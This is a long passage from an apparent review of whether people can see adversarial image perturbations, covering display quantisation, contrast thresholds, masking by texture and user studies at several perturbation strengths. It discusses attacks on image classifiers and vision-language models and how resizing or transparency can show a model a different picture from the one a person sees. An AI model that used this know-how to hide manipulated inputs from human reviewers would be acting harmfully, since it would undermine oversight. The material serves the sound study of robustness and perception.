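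*CAMBI* (Tandon, Afonso and colleagues, 2021), named after the index of banding it describes, comes closer to testing whether viewers can see a one-step difference. The researchers, most of them at Netflix, reduced 10-bit video to 8 bits. They point out that without dithering, the two sides of a false contour differ by exactly one 8-bit step, and they show a sky in which such bands are plainly visible. Twenty-three viewers who knew what banding looks like rated 86 clips on laptops, and the average ratings ranged from "unwatchable" to "imperceptible". All the clips had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, which means a root-mean-square error of less than about 2.6 steps. But every clip had also been compressed, at one of three strengths, so the ratings reflect other faults as well as one-step edges.

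The controlled experiments remove that complication. In *Perceptually motivated model for predicting banding artefacts in high-dynamic range images*, Kim and colleagues displayed four gradients at a time in a completely dark room. Three were smooth, and the observer had to find the one with bands. A computer adjusted the steps between bands from trial to trial to find the smallest step the observer could detect. As a fraction of the luminance, this threshold was highest when the display was very dim, fell as it got brighter, then stayed level up to 10,000 cd/m². There were only four observers, two of whom also wrote the paper.

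To explain why bands are visible, Kim and colleagues subtract the smooth gradient from the banded one. This leaves a sawtooth, which rises or falls steadily across each band and jumps back by one step at the edge. Its strongest component is a wave with one cycle per band and an amplitude of the step divided by π. For the sky above, at 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, that wave has an amplitude of about 0.4% and a frequency of 0.6 cycles per degree. A perturbation whose signs alternate from one pixel to the next has 30 cycles per degree at the same distance, and the eye is far less sensitive to patterns that fine. A shallower gradient has wider bands, which Kim and colleagues found made the same step easier to see. They add that early visual processing exaggerates the difference at an edge.

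In *A visual model for predicting chromatic banding artifacts*, Denes, Ash and colleagues (2019) gave nine people a similar task in a virtual-reality headset and found that darker gradients needed more bits before the bands disappeared. This held for both sRGB and PQ, a curve designed for high-dynamic-range video, but the number of bits needed varied more with brightness for sRGB. The sRGB result fits the calculation above, in which dark steps have the greatest contrast, and a headset preserves that contrast because no room light falls on the display. According to Froehlich's *Content Aware Quantization* (2014), PQ needs 12 bits to cover its full range of 0 to 10,000 cd/m² without visible artefacts in any content.

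### Steps too coarse for testing eyesight

For people who measure vision on computer screens, an 8-bit step is often too big, not too small as in the usual explanation. None of the three tablets that Tahir and colleagues measured could exactly reproduce the faintest letters of the Pelli–Robson chart, a standard printed test of contrast sensitivity. Some faint striped patterns had to be drawn with fewer than five levels of luminance.

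Paniagua-Diaz, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a screen-based test on patients with floaters, the specks that drift across some people's vision. In *Light Scattering by Vitreous of Humans With Vision Degrading Myodesopsia From Floaters*, they write that people with normal contrast sensitivity can typically see smaller differences than an 8-bit screen can show. Their software therefore dithers blocks of 2×2 pixels, so that raising one of the four pixels by a step raises the block's average by a quarter of a step. But in the group's earlier tests, which used ring-shaped letters in dim light, people without the condition needed a contrast of about 2.4%. That is more than one step at mid-grey, so whether people can see differences smaller than a step depends on what they are looking at and under what conditions.

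A small bar that differs from a plain grey background by a single step should be visible, at least without much reflected light. *Filling-In and Suppression of Visual Perception from Context* reports an experiment on a 14-bit display, in which observers could detect a bar 0.9 degrees long and 0.165 degrees wide (about 54 by 10 pixels at 60 pixels per degree) when it was about 1% brighter than a plain background of 15.6 cd/m². On the 80 cd/m² reference screen, a grey of 122 has the same luminance as that background, and one step there is a contrast of 1.8%, more than the observers needed.

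Cai and colleagues modified the models to accept floating-point images because the errors of 8-bit rounding are often larger than the smallest contrasts people can detect. Their faintest test patterns were stripes whose luminance rose and fell by 0.1% around a background of 100 cd/m². On the screen they assumed, that background corresponds to a pixel value of 137, where one step changes the luminance by 1.6%. Rounding would have turned those stripes, and any others that rose and fell by less than about 0.8%, into a uniform grey. A model tested on the rounded files would have seemed unable to detect these patterns, even if it could detect them in the floating-point images.

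Display precision alone cannot explain why people miss adversarial perturbations. It explains why they miss changes of less than half a step, which an 8-bit file rounds away. But a one-step change reaches the viewer, and people can see it on a plain background if it covers enough area. The reason they miss it in a photograph must have more to do with how the changes are arranged and what surrounds them.

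Scaling also affects the arrangement of pixels. When a viewer enlarges a 224-pixel picture to fill a screen, each pixel becomes a block, so a pixel-fine perturbation becomes coarser and usually easier to see. When a screen shows a large photograph at reduced size, the software may average several pixels into one, and changes of opposite sign partly cancel. If the signs are random, averaging four pixels halves the typical change. Two people who open the same file can therefore see perturbations of different strength and fineness, and neither may match what the model receives after its own resizing.

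### When the model receives a different picture

Resizing can cause a much larger discrepancy than that. Some programs shrink a picture by averaging all the pixels in each patch, while others use only a few of them. With most photographs the results look nearly the same, but fine detail can come out very differently, and in unusual images the small version may show something that a viewer of the full-sized picture does not see.

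Transparency can also make a model's input differ from what a viewer sees. Some formats, such as PNG, can store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. The colour on the screen is then α × (pixel's colour) + (1 − α) × (background colour), with α between 0 and 1. The web accessibility organisation WebAIM warns designers that lowering alpha reduces contrast because the colour underneath shows through. What a person sees therefore depends partly on the page behind the image. For example, a black logo with transparent surroundings is visible on a white page but not on a black one. The model receives a different picture from the viewer's if the software that prepares its input uses another background or discards the alpha values.

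The discrepancy in such a case comes from the software on the two routes, not from limits on human sight. It can look like an adversarial perturbation because a person and a model give different answers about one file. But the difference between their two pictures may be far above any visual threshold. A person would see it if the model's actual input were displayed on a screen, whereas GoogLeNet's input for the altered panda would still look like a panda.

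## What is the smallest image difference a person can see?

Changing a value in an image file by one step normally changes the light from the screen. Whether a viewer can see the difference depends on how bright the area is, how fine the pattern is, how much of the picture it covers and the image underneath it. Vision scientists have measured these effects, mostly with faint stripes on plain grey screens. Their results give a fair estimate of when a one-step pattern should be invisible.

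### A threshold is a rate of detection

The simplest experiment would show people patterns of different strengths and ask whether they see anything. But the answers would depend on caution as well as eyesight. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every look produces an internal response that varies at random, and that a pattern raises the average response. The observer says "yes" when the response exceeds some personal criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the rise in the average response divided by the standard deviation of the random variation:

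d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of trials with a pattern on which the observer says "yes", F is the share of trials without one on which the observer says "yes", and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Suppose a cautious observer reports a pattern on 50% of the trials that contain one and 2% of those that don't, while a bolder observer reports one on 85% and 15%. Both have a d′ of about 2.1, so they detect the pattern about equally well, and the bolder observer reports it more often only because of a greater willingness to say "yes".

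Most laboratories avoid the problem with two-alternative forced choice. In each trial, the observer sees two pictures, side by side or one after the other, and has to pick the one that contains the pattern. The observer's caution has little effect on the result, because they can't decline to answer, and someone who sees nothing will guess correctly about half the time.

Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019), in *Learning to Observe*, used this method with 120 people and 300 photographs. They brightened or darkened one object in a photograph, showed the result beside the original for five seconds and asked which was the original. After each answer, a program chose the next strength to test. The share of correct answers rises with the strength x along an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. The curve they fitted can be written as

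P(x) = 1 − ½ · 2^(−(x/t)^b),

where b sets the steepness and t is the threshold. At x = t the observer is right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfection.

The 75% criterion is a convention. Meese and Summers (2012), in *Theory and data for area summation of contrast with and without uncertainty*, defined their thresholds at 81.6% correct. They put b at about 4 in experiments on faint stripes, which makes their threshold about 10% higher than the 75% threshold. With the same b, an observer is right about 52% of the time at half the 75% threshold, 62% at four fifths of it, and more than 98% at one and a half times it. People therefore still detect something below the threshold, but it may take many trials to show this. A score of 52% is two standard errors above guessing only after about 2,500 trials.

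A perturbation is "below threshold" if people detect it less often than some agreed rate under the conditions of the test. An older account, high-threshold theory, held instead that a detector either registered the pattern or sent no signal at all. Meese and Summers recount that experiments ruled this out, partly because measured thresholds depended on how often people guessed, even after the standard correction for guessing.

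Those conditions usually make changes easier to see, because the observer knows there is something to find and often has the original for comparison. Someone who just looks at a photograph will miss changes well above the laboratory threshold.

### Bright and dark areas

In good light, the smallest luminance difference ΔL that a person can detect is proportional to the luminance L of the background. This is Weber's law:

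ΔL = kL, so the threshold contrast ΔL/L equals k.

The constant k depends on the pattern but not on the luminance. In dim light the de Vries–Rose law applies instead:

ΔL = k′√L, so the threshold contrast equals k′/√L.

Here, making the background four times as bright halves the lowest detectable contrast. The usual explanation is that light arrives as separate photons. If a patch of the retina receives N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, and a difference has to be large enough to distinguish from that variation.

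Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined the measurements of 18 studies in a model, *castleCSF*, in which the two laws approximate different parts of one curve. The change from one law to the other happens at a lower luminance for coarse patterns than for fine ones. Above about 1,000 to 2,000 cd/m², sensitivity to differences in brightness falls, especially for coarse patterns.

The laws give opposite predictions about whether an adversarial perturbation is easier to see in dark or lighter areas. Without reflected light, a one-step change has about three times as much contrast at a grey of 32 as at 128. If Weber's law held throughout, the threshold contrast would be the same at both greys, so the perturbation would be easier to see in the dark area. But the dark grey has only a fifteenth of the luminance, and by the de Vries–Rose law that would raise the threshold contrast 3.9 times,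 making the perturbation harder to see there. Fine patterns should be closer to the de Vries–Rose prediction. The comparison is rough, because in a real photograph the eye adapts partly to the brighter areas nearby.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Sensitivity also depends strongly on how fine a pattern is to the eye. Researchers measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of visual angle. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast a person can detect, so a threshold of 1% is a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against fineness. For steady patterns of light and dark, it peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree according to Cai and colleagues, who used castleCSF as their standard for human vision.

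Sensitivity falls for coarse stripes because cells in the visual system respond to differences from their surroundings, a mechanism called lateral inhibition. This helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting. Fine stripes are harder to see because the eye's optics blur them together before the light reaches the retina.

Watson (2018), in *The Field of View, the Field of Resolution*, gives a simple formula for the fine side. For a patch of stripes of fixed size, with a blurred outline whose standard deviation is half a degree, the sensitivity S is

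log₁₀ S = 1.739 + 0.391 log₁₀ L − 0.060F,

where L is the luminance in cd/m² and F the number of cycles per degree. Watson fitted the decline with F to the average thresholds of 16 observers, for patterns finer than 4 cycles per degree. On a background of 30 cd/m², where those observers were tested, the formula gives a lowest detectable contrast of 0.8% at 4 cycles per degree. At 100 cd/m² it gives 0.5%. Every further 5 cycles per degree roughly halves the sensitivity, so at 30 cycles per degree and 30 cd/m² the contrast has to reach 30%.

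These are averages. The typical error of castleCSF is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, which Ashraf and colleagues note is about as much as one observer differs from another. A particular person may therefore still see a pattern calculated to be 20% below the threshold, but is much more likely to miss one at a tenth of the threshold.

### The resolution limit

Black and white stripes merge into grey when they are fine enough. The standard for normal eyesight, 20/20 vision, corresponds to details one sixtieth of a degree wide, so many engineers have assumed that no one can benefit from more than 60 pixels per degree. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, tested this assumption with a 27-inch monitor that slid along a track towards or away from the observer. Moving the monitor let them vary the pixels per degree smoothly without resizing the picture in software,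 which would have altered the stripes.

Eighteen people with normal or corrected vision, aged 13 to 46, had to say which of two intervals contained a patch of stripes, each one or a few whole pixels wide. The average limit for black-and-white stripes was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and some individuals reached about 120 pixels per degree. Twelve participants also compared sharp text with slightly coarser text, and their limits were similar. Watson's formula gives a fairly close result, predicting that full-contrast stripes disappear at 42 cycles per degree at the experiment's luminance of 100 cd/m².

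For coloured stripes, the limit was 89 pixels per degree for red and green and 53 for yellow and violet. The red-green figure is surprisingly high, since the castleCSF paper estimates a limit of only about 12 cycles per degree, or 24 pixels per degree, for red-green vision on its own. The gap probably arises because red and green that look equally bright to an average observer differ slightly in brightness for most individuals. The 2025 experiment did not adjust the colours for each person, so some participants may have detected a brightness difference. The same difference would help a person looking at an ordinary screen.

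Resolution drops quickly away from the point where a person is looking. Ten degrees above or below that point, the limit was 2.3 times lower for black and white and nearly five times lower for both pairs of colours.

All these limits apply to high-contrast patterns. The black and white stripes had a contrast of 96%, more than fifty times that of a one-step change at mid-grey. A viewer at 60 pixels per degree can see single-pixel stripes in black and white, so resolution alone does not hide a pixel-scale perturbation in brightness. But the average observer can't resolve alternating yellow and violet pixels at this resolution, even at high contrast, so some of the coloured speckle in an adversarial perturbation is too fine to see.

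### Texture

Plain grey screens are the easiest background on which to find a faint pattern. Grass, gravel or fur makes the same pattern harder to see, an effect called masking. Winkler and Süsstrunk, in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, measured it with random noise, which resembles an adversarial perturbation more than stripes do. Thirteen people looked at greyscale photographs of faces, textures and other subjects, and at one uniform grey picture. They had to say which of two copies contained the noise. (They could also answer "don't know", which brings back some of the dependence on caution that forced choice is meant to remove.)

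The grey picture had the lowest threshold for every type of noise. In the photographs, the threshold depended on the smoothest spot within the noisy area, and the participants said that they looked for such spots. Winkler and Süsstrunk therefore slid a small square across the area and took the lowest standard deviation of the pixel values inside it, σ. The strength of noise that people could just detect then followed

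threshold ∝ σ^s,

with s equal to 0.74 for noise that contained all frequencies and 0.46 for noise limited to 10–20 cycles per degree. If one texture varies ten times as much as another, it raises the first threshold 5.5 times and the second 2.9 times. The best correlation came from squares of about 9×9 pixels, roughly a third of a degree wide, so one small smooth patch may be enough to give the noise away.

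A texture masks a pattern best when the two are about equally fine. In experiments with stripes, Legge and Foley (*Contrast masking in human vision*, 1980) found that masking fell to half its maximum when the mask was about 40% coarser than the target, or twice as fine. Large folds in a curtain would therefore do little to hide speckle, while the weave might hide it well. Very faint masks made the target easier to detect. Winkler and Süsstrunk saw no sign of this effect in photographs, but they suspected that none of their pictures was smooth enough to reveal it.

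The amount of texture only partly predicts the threshold for seeing noise. Alam and colleagues published a larger database in 2014, with noise thresholds for 1,080 partly overlapping image patches. *Human Perception in Computer Vision* (Dekel, 2017) compares several ways to predict these thresholds. Patch contrast explained 27% of the variation in them, and a detailed model of human vision explained 60%. One person's thresholds explained 84% of the variation in another's, so most of the variation left unexplained by the model comes from real differences between patches. *Visual masking in natural scenes* describes measurements of the same kind, with noise at 3.7 cycles per degree in patches from 30 photographs. Those thresholds varied with the patch's complexity, brightness and fineness of texture.

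Dekel also found that an ordinary image classifier could predict the thresholds about as well as the model of human vision, based on how much the noise changed the network's internal activity, averaged over its layers. Random noise that people see easily thus tends to change that activity more, even though an adversarial perturbation that people can't see can change the network's answer.

### How the eye adds up weak signals

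Human vision, like a classifier, combines weak signals. People detect a large patch of faint stripes at a lower contrast than a small one. A common description of this pooling is

R = (|c₁|^β + |c₂|^β + … + |cₙ|^β)^(1/β),

where c₁ to cₙ are the responses to n parts of the pattern and R is the combined response. If β were 1, the responses would simply add up. The larger β is, the more the strongest single response determines the result. Measurements usually give a β of 3 or 4.

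With n equal responses of size c, the formula reduces to R = c·n^(1/β). If β is 4, a pattern must cover 16 times the area to halve the contrast needed to detect it. Baldwin and Meese found this fourth-root rule at the centre of gaze, just outside it and further into the periphery, after adjusting the stripes for the lower sensitivity away from the centre.

An ideal detector does much better. Suppose it knows the exact pattern and multiplies each element by the sign it expects, so that every contribution is positive. The signal then grows as n. If each element also carries independent random noise, the total noise grows only as √n, and the ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of √n. For the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, the comparison is:

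| Way of combining the values | Gain over a single value |
|---|---|
| Matched detector, independent noise | 388 |
| Pooling with β = 3 | 53 |
| Pooling with β = 4 | 20 |

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the eye treats every number in the file as a separate signal of equal strength and pools them over the whole picture. But the three colour values of a pixel act on the same spot of the retina, the eye's optics blur neighbouring pixels together, and sensitivity falls with distance from the centre of gaze. People also pool finer patterns over a smaller area. In castleCSF, this area shrinks roughly with the square of the fineness, so stripes twice as fine are pooled over only a quarter of the area. The real gain for a pixel-scale pattern is therefore likely to be well below 20. A classifier's weighted sum can add contributions with their signs as a matched detector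 does, although a classifier is not a matched detector limited by noise.

Researchers still disagree about why human pooling is so weak. One explanation is that each part of the pattern gives the observer a separate chance to notice it, and extra chances help less and less. Meese and Summers argue instead that the visual system squares the response at each location, picks up independent noise there, and then adds the results. For n locations at contrast c, the signal is proportional to nc² and the noise to √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √n·c². To keep that ratio constant as n grows, c has to fall as n^(−1/4), which is the fourth-root rule.

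Meese and Summers tested ten versions of these ideas with patches of stripes from 1 to 32 cycles wide, shown for a tenth of a second. Patch size stayed the same from trial to trial in some sessions and varied unpredictably in others. Only the squaring model fitted both the thresholds and the steepness of the psychometric functions. The study had only three observers, including Meese and Summers. If they are right, squaring also discards the signs of the responses at each location, and a model's vulnerability depends on those signs.

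### A one-step pattern on a 224-pixel picture

All these limits apply when someone looks at a perturbed picture. Take a 224×224 image viewed in a dark room at 60 pixels per degree, which makes it 3.7 degrees wide. The image starts as a uniform grey of 128, and the perturbation alternately raises and lowers its pixel columns by one step in all three channels. The resulting stripes have a contrast of 1.7% and a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, the highest this pixel grid can show. Because the stripes have sharp edges, their main component is a smooth wave with 4/π times their contrast, or 2.2%.

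The table gives the lowest detectable contrast according to Watson's formula, for screens with a white of 80 cd/m² and 400 cd/m². The lower rows apply when the viewer enlarges the picture and the software draws each pixel as a uniform block. The last row lies just outside the range of the fit.

| Enlargement | Cycles per degree | Threshold, 80 cd/m² screen | Threshold, 400 cd/m² screen |
|---|---|---|---|
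| None | 30 | 38% | 20% |
| 2 times | 15 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 times | 7.5 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 8 times | 3.75 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

At the original size, the stripes are 9 to 17 times too faint to see. The picture covers about 18 times the area of the patches in Watson's data, which by the fourth-root rule might halve the thresholds, but the stripes would still be at least four times too faint. They are hidden by the eye's low sensitivity to faint, fine patterns. The screen does display them, and they are within the eye's resolution limit, since a viewer could see them if they were black and white.

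Enlarging the image makes the stripes easier to see without changing their contrast. At twice the size, the stripes come close to the threshold, and many people would probably see them on the brighter screen. At four times the size, they exceed the threshold on both screens. Moving closer has much the same effect, as long as the eye can still focus. If the software smooths the picture as it enlarges it, the stripes lose some contrast and have to be enlarged more before they can be seen.

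Regular stripes are the easiest pattern to hide, however, because nearly all their strength is at the finest scale. If each pixel instead goes up or down by one step at random, the pattern also contains coarser variations, because some neighbouring pixels change in the same direction by chance. At 60 pixels per degree, about 5% of its power lies between 2 and 8 cycles per degree, where the eye is most sensitive. That part has a root-mean-square contrast of about 0.4%. For stripes of 4 cycles per degree, the thresholds are about 0.7% on the dimmer screen and 0.4% on the brighter one, before any allowance for the larger area. This comparison suggests that a random one-step pattern on flat grey is close to the limit of visibility, but it isn't conclusive, because people are probably worse at detecting noise than stripes. If the pattern is enlarged to four times the size, about half of its power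 falls in the sensitive range and it should be visible.

Now suppose the picture shows fur that varies ten times as much as a faintly textured wall. Winkler and Süsstrunk's results imply that random noise has to be 3 to 5.5 times stronger to be visible on the fur than on the wall. The threshold should rise at least as much from flat grey to fur, because grey had the lowest threshold. That increase is enough to hide the random one-step pattern at the original size. It could also hide the regular stripes at four times the size, where they are only 1.3 to 2.4 times above the threshold for flat grey. Enlargement helps less on fur because it enlarges the hairs along with the perturbation.

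In a photograph of an animal, an out-of-focus background or a patch of sky is nearly as smooth as the grey picture. A perturbation with the same ε everywhere is as strong there as it is on the fur. Someone who zooms in on the fur may see nothing, then notice the speckle at once in the sky behind it.

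## Do people notice adversarial perturbations when asked to look for them?

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw 50 photographs of birds and judged whether each one had been perturbed. The instructions included two examples, one with an eight-step change and one with a one-step change, each paired with an unaltered photograph. The second example showed people that the task could be hard.

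The 50 pictures were ten photographs in five versions each: unaltered, and with an ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. The photographs came from a pool of 1,000 that covered 200 species, and all were 224×224 pixels. The perturbations targeted a ResNet50 network in one version of the survey and DenseNet121, a network of a different design, in the other. Each person saw ten pictures at each strength, so there were 3,300 answers for every value of ε.

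Redgrave and Czajka also measured how well classifiers identified the birds at the same values of ε. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The last column of the table shows results for a network given "friendly" adversarial training, which uses the mildest perturbations that still cause errors.

| ε | People | ResNet50 accuracy | DenseNet121 accuracy | ResNet50 accuracy, friendly adversarial training |
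|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no figure stated | 73.72% | 76.88% | 53.19% |
| 1 step | almost always missed the change | 0.15% | 0.05% | 43.95% |
| 2 steps | detected it poorly | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.26% |
| 4 steps | noticed it more than half the time | 0.00% | 0.01% | 20.89% |
| 8 steps | noticed it more than 80% of the time | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.60% |

The undefended networks fail nearly completely at one step, where people notice almost nothing. The defended network does much better but still loses 9 percentage points at one step and 18 at two. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that the weakest attacks are the most dangerous when a person supervises a model, because an operator could spot the cause of most failures at eight steps but not at one.

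One step is not always enough to fool a model. On the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet18 still classified 39% correctly at one step and 6% at two. These images are smaller and the task is easier, with ten broad classes instead of 200 bird species, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

### False alarms

A detection rate of 80% means little unless we know how often the same people called an unaltered picture perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot this false-alarm rate but don't give the number. Four fifths of their pictures were perturbed, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time.

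The sensitivity measure d′ from signal detection theory depends on the missing false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures that people call perturbed. If people call 82% of the eight-step pictures perturbed and 10% of the unaltered ones, d′ is 2.2 and they see the change easily. If the false-alarm rate is 50%, d′ is only 0.9, close to an ordinary laboratory threshold. The low rates are just as ambiguous. If people call 20% of the one-step pictures perturbed and the false-alarm rate is also 20%, they can't see the change. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, d′ is 0.8, enough to pick the altered picture out of a pair about 71% of the time.

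*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and tests whether people notice the perturbations. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and labelled each one as perturbed or unaltered. At eight steps, they labelled 27.4% of the perturbed pictures and 6.9% of the unaltered ones as perturbed. At 16 steps, the figures were 42% and 2%. The paper stresses that participants failed to detect 58% of the perturbed pictures at 16 steps.

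Those participants were very cautious about calling a picture perturbed, however. Their d′ was about 0.9 at eight steps and 1.9 at 16. If they had compared pairs, they should have picked the perturbed picture about 73% of the time at eight steps and 90% at 16. These percentages are approximate because the conversion uses group averages and the bell-curve model. A change that people fail to report more often than not can therefore be well above the threshold of vision.

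We should expect some false alarms, because ordinary photographs contain grain, compression marks and odd lighting. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants rated pictures from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 meaning conspicuous perturbations that spoiled the image. Unaltered originals received a 4 or 5 in 7.4% of ratings. Guo and colleagues (2022) corrected for false alarms in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, where detection of one set of perturbations was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

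### How the task changes the answer

Someone who sees a single picture has to decide whether a faint speckle belongs to the photograph. This is closest to everyday viewing, because a real inspector may not have the original, as Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) note in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. Even Redgrave and Czajka's test gave participants some help, because every photograph appeared in five versions, which an attentive participant could compare from memory.

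Showing the original beside the altered picture removes that uncertainty, but the answers offered can create another. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes perturbations for people to add to photographs of themselves to stop image generators from learning to imitate them. Twenty-six volunteers saw pairs of face photographs, an original and a perturbed copy, and answered "first", "second" or "both images are the same". They were right 35% of the time at four steps, 60.8% at eight and 88.3% at 16.

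The paper treats 35% as chance because there were three answers. But every pair contained a perturbed picture, so "the same" was always wrong. An honest participant who saw no difference would have scored 0%, and one who guessed a side would have scored 50%. If the answers were 35% correct, 35% the wrong side and 30% "the same", people saw nothing. But they could also have been 35% correct and 65% "the same", which would mean people were correct every time they chose a side. The paper gives only the total error rate, which fits both. The eight-step result is clearer, because guessing alone is unlikely to produce 60.8%.

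Including some identical pairs would have helped settle the question. *SSTA* (2023) included them when testing a different kind of attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of adding noise. Participants saw the clean picture on the left, had up to 100 seconds for each judgement and could zoom in as far as they liked. Zooming matters a lot for noise that varies from pixel to pixel, as the thresholds for stripes show.

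Switching between the two pictures in the same place is probably the most sensitive arrangement, because every changed pixel then flickers. Sen and colleagues used a similar method. Participants started from an unaltered 299×299 photograph and pressed arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the perturbation until they judged the picture just noticeably different. For a gradient-sign perturbation, each press moved every value by about a quarter of a step before rounding, so the picture on the screen changed roughly every fourth press. For the familiar panda, the median participant stopped when the changes totalled 1,068,581 steps over 268,203 values, or about 4 steps each.

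Each person decided how sure to be before stopping, so that figure is not a forced-choice threshold. The same people might well have picked out a weaker perturbation if they had been made to choose.

Short viewing times and a different question can make changes seem harder to notice. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw pairs of pictures for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed its colours and 43.3% when it had changed its texture. Both figures are close to the 50% expected if people couldn't tell which picture was real, but the workers may still have seen a difference. A person can see that a car is red in one picture and blue in the other without knowing which colour is original.

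It is hard to say how much expertise helps. The 28 observers in *IAP* (2025) all had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples. They compared original pictures with versions in which an attack had altered only a small patch. They identified the altered picture in 94.5% of pairs for one attack and 4.2% for another, which was designed to place its patch where people would overlook it. Knowing what to look for evidently didn't help with the second attack, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

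These results don't isolate the effect of the task, because the studies also used different attacks and pictures. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* comes closest, with a second test of its own attack at 16 steps. Ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and were told that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were. They had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed, so the average selection rate was fixed at 50%. They selected 84% of the pictures from the most visible attack, which used up much of their quota, and 32% of those from the paper's own attack. In the first test, people had called 42% of the pictures from that attack perturbed.

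### Results at different strengths

The table covers the studies that report results for a known ε and for perturbations spread over the whole picture. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which attacked models that locate a person's joints, also belongs with them. It asked 36 people to grade the difference between an original and a perturbed picture as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The study left out changes below one step because the display would round them away.

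| Study | Task | Observers | ε in steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single picture, perturbed or not | 330 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Almost always missed at 1; noticed over half the time at 4 and over 80% at 8 |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Single picture, perturbed or clean | 10 groups | 8, 16 | 27.4% and 42% noticed; false alarms 6.9% and 2% |
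| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Pair side by side, three answers | 26 | 4, 8, 16 | 35%, 60.8% and 88.3% correct |
| *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* | Pair side by side, three grades | 36 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Mean grade below 2 up to 8 steps, above 2.5 at 16 and 32 |
| Sen and colleagues | Adjustment in place | 42 | adjustable | Median of about 4 for gradient-sign noise on the panda |

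Most people may have seen a difference even where the mean grade is below 2. A mean of 1.8 could come from a group in which 80% saw a difference and 20% did not. The pose study is therefore compatible with most people noticing eight steps, as Redgrave and Czajka's participants did.

The studies disagree most at eight steps, where one single-picture study reports a detection rate of over 80% and another reports 27.4%. Participants' caution may explain part of the gap, and so may differences between the attacks, which can produce very different patterns within the same ε. None of these studies shows people reliably noticing a one-step change, and they agree that at 16 steps people detect most attacks at well above the guessing rate.

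Before such studies existed, researchers estimated visibility by looking at their own examples. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated that gradient-sign changes become visible at about 15 steps. For a slower attack that changes some values far more than others, its estimate was an average change of 15 steps or a largest change of 100. Fifteen steps is nearly four times the median that Sen and colleagues later measured on the panda, so the early figure is now only of historical interest.

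Attackers sometimes need changes larger than one or two steps. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably or to fool a network trained to resist it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* both used changes of up to about 16 steps against models whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Attackers can most easily fool a network without anyone noticing when they have full access to it and it is undefended.

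### Screens, distances and attention

Redgrave and Czajka don't report what screens their participants used, how far away they sat, whether they zoomed in or how long they looked. Online studies rarely control these things, and each can change the visibility of a one-step pattern severalfold. Redgrave and Czajka's result is a fair guide to what people notice on their own devices under ordinary conditions, but it can't be converted into a threshold contrast. Someone with a bright screen and an enlarged picture might still see the one-step changes.

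Online participants may also not be paying attention. Sen and colleagues included four trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth key press, and they excluded anyone who failed to stop within two presses of the change. This removed 26 of their 68 participants, though some may have just held the key down too long. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for collecting ratings of altered images, also has attention checks. Redgrave and Czajka describe no such checks. Inattentive answers would make strong perturbations seem harder to see than they are.

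In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues tested 18 non-specialist observers in a laboratory with controlled lighting. All had passed tests of eyesight and colour vision. They sat seven picture heights from a 27-inch monitor. If "picture" refers to the 299-pixel photographs, the observers saw about 37 pixels per degree. The finest pattern would then have 18 cycles per degree, compared with 30 at the distance assumed for the one-step stripes. By Watson's formula, people could detect it at about a fifth of the contrast they would need at 30.

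The observers rated 360 perturbed pictures on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The pictures were made from 12 photographs, each perturbed by six attacks at five strengths. The observers knew that the original was always on the left and the perturbed copy on the right, which should have encouraged them to report a difference. The average ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale, except for a cluster at the imperceptible end. Most of that cluster came from one attack, DeepFool, whose perturbations the observers often could not detect even with the original alongside.

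## Does a limit on pixel change measure what people can see?

Two perturbations with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility, yet many researchers treat ε as the boundary of what people can see. They have good reasons to use such a limit, but these have little to do with eyesight.

### Why researchers set a limit

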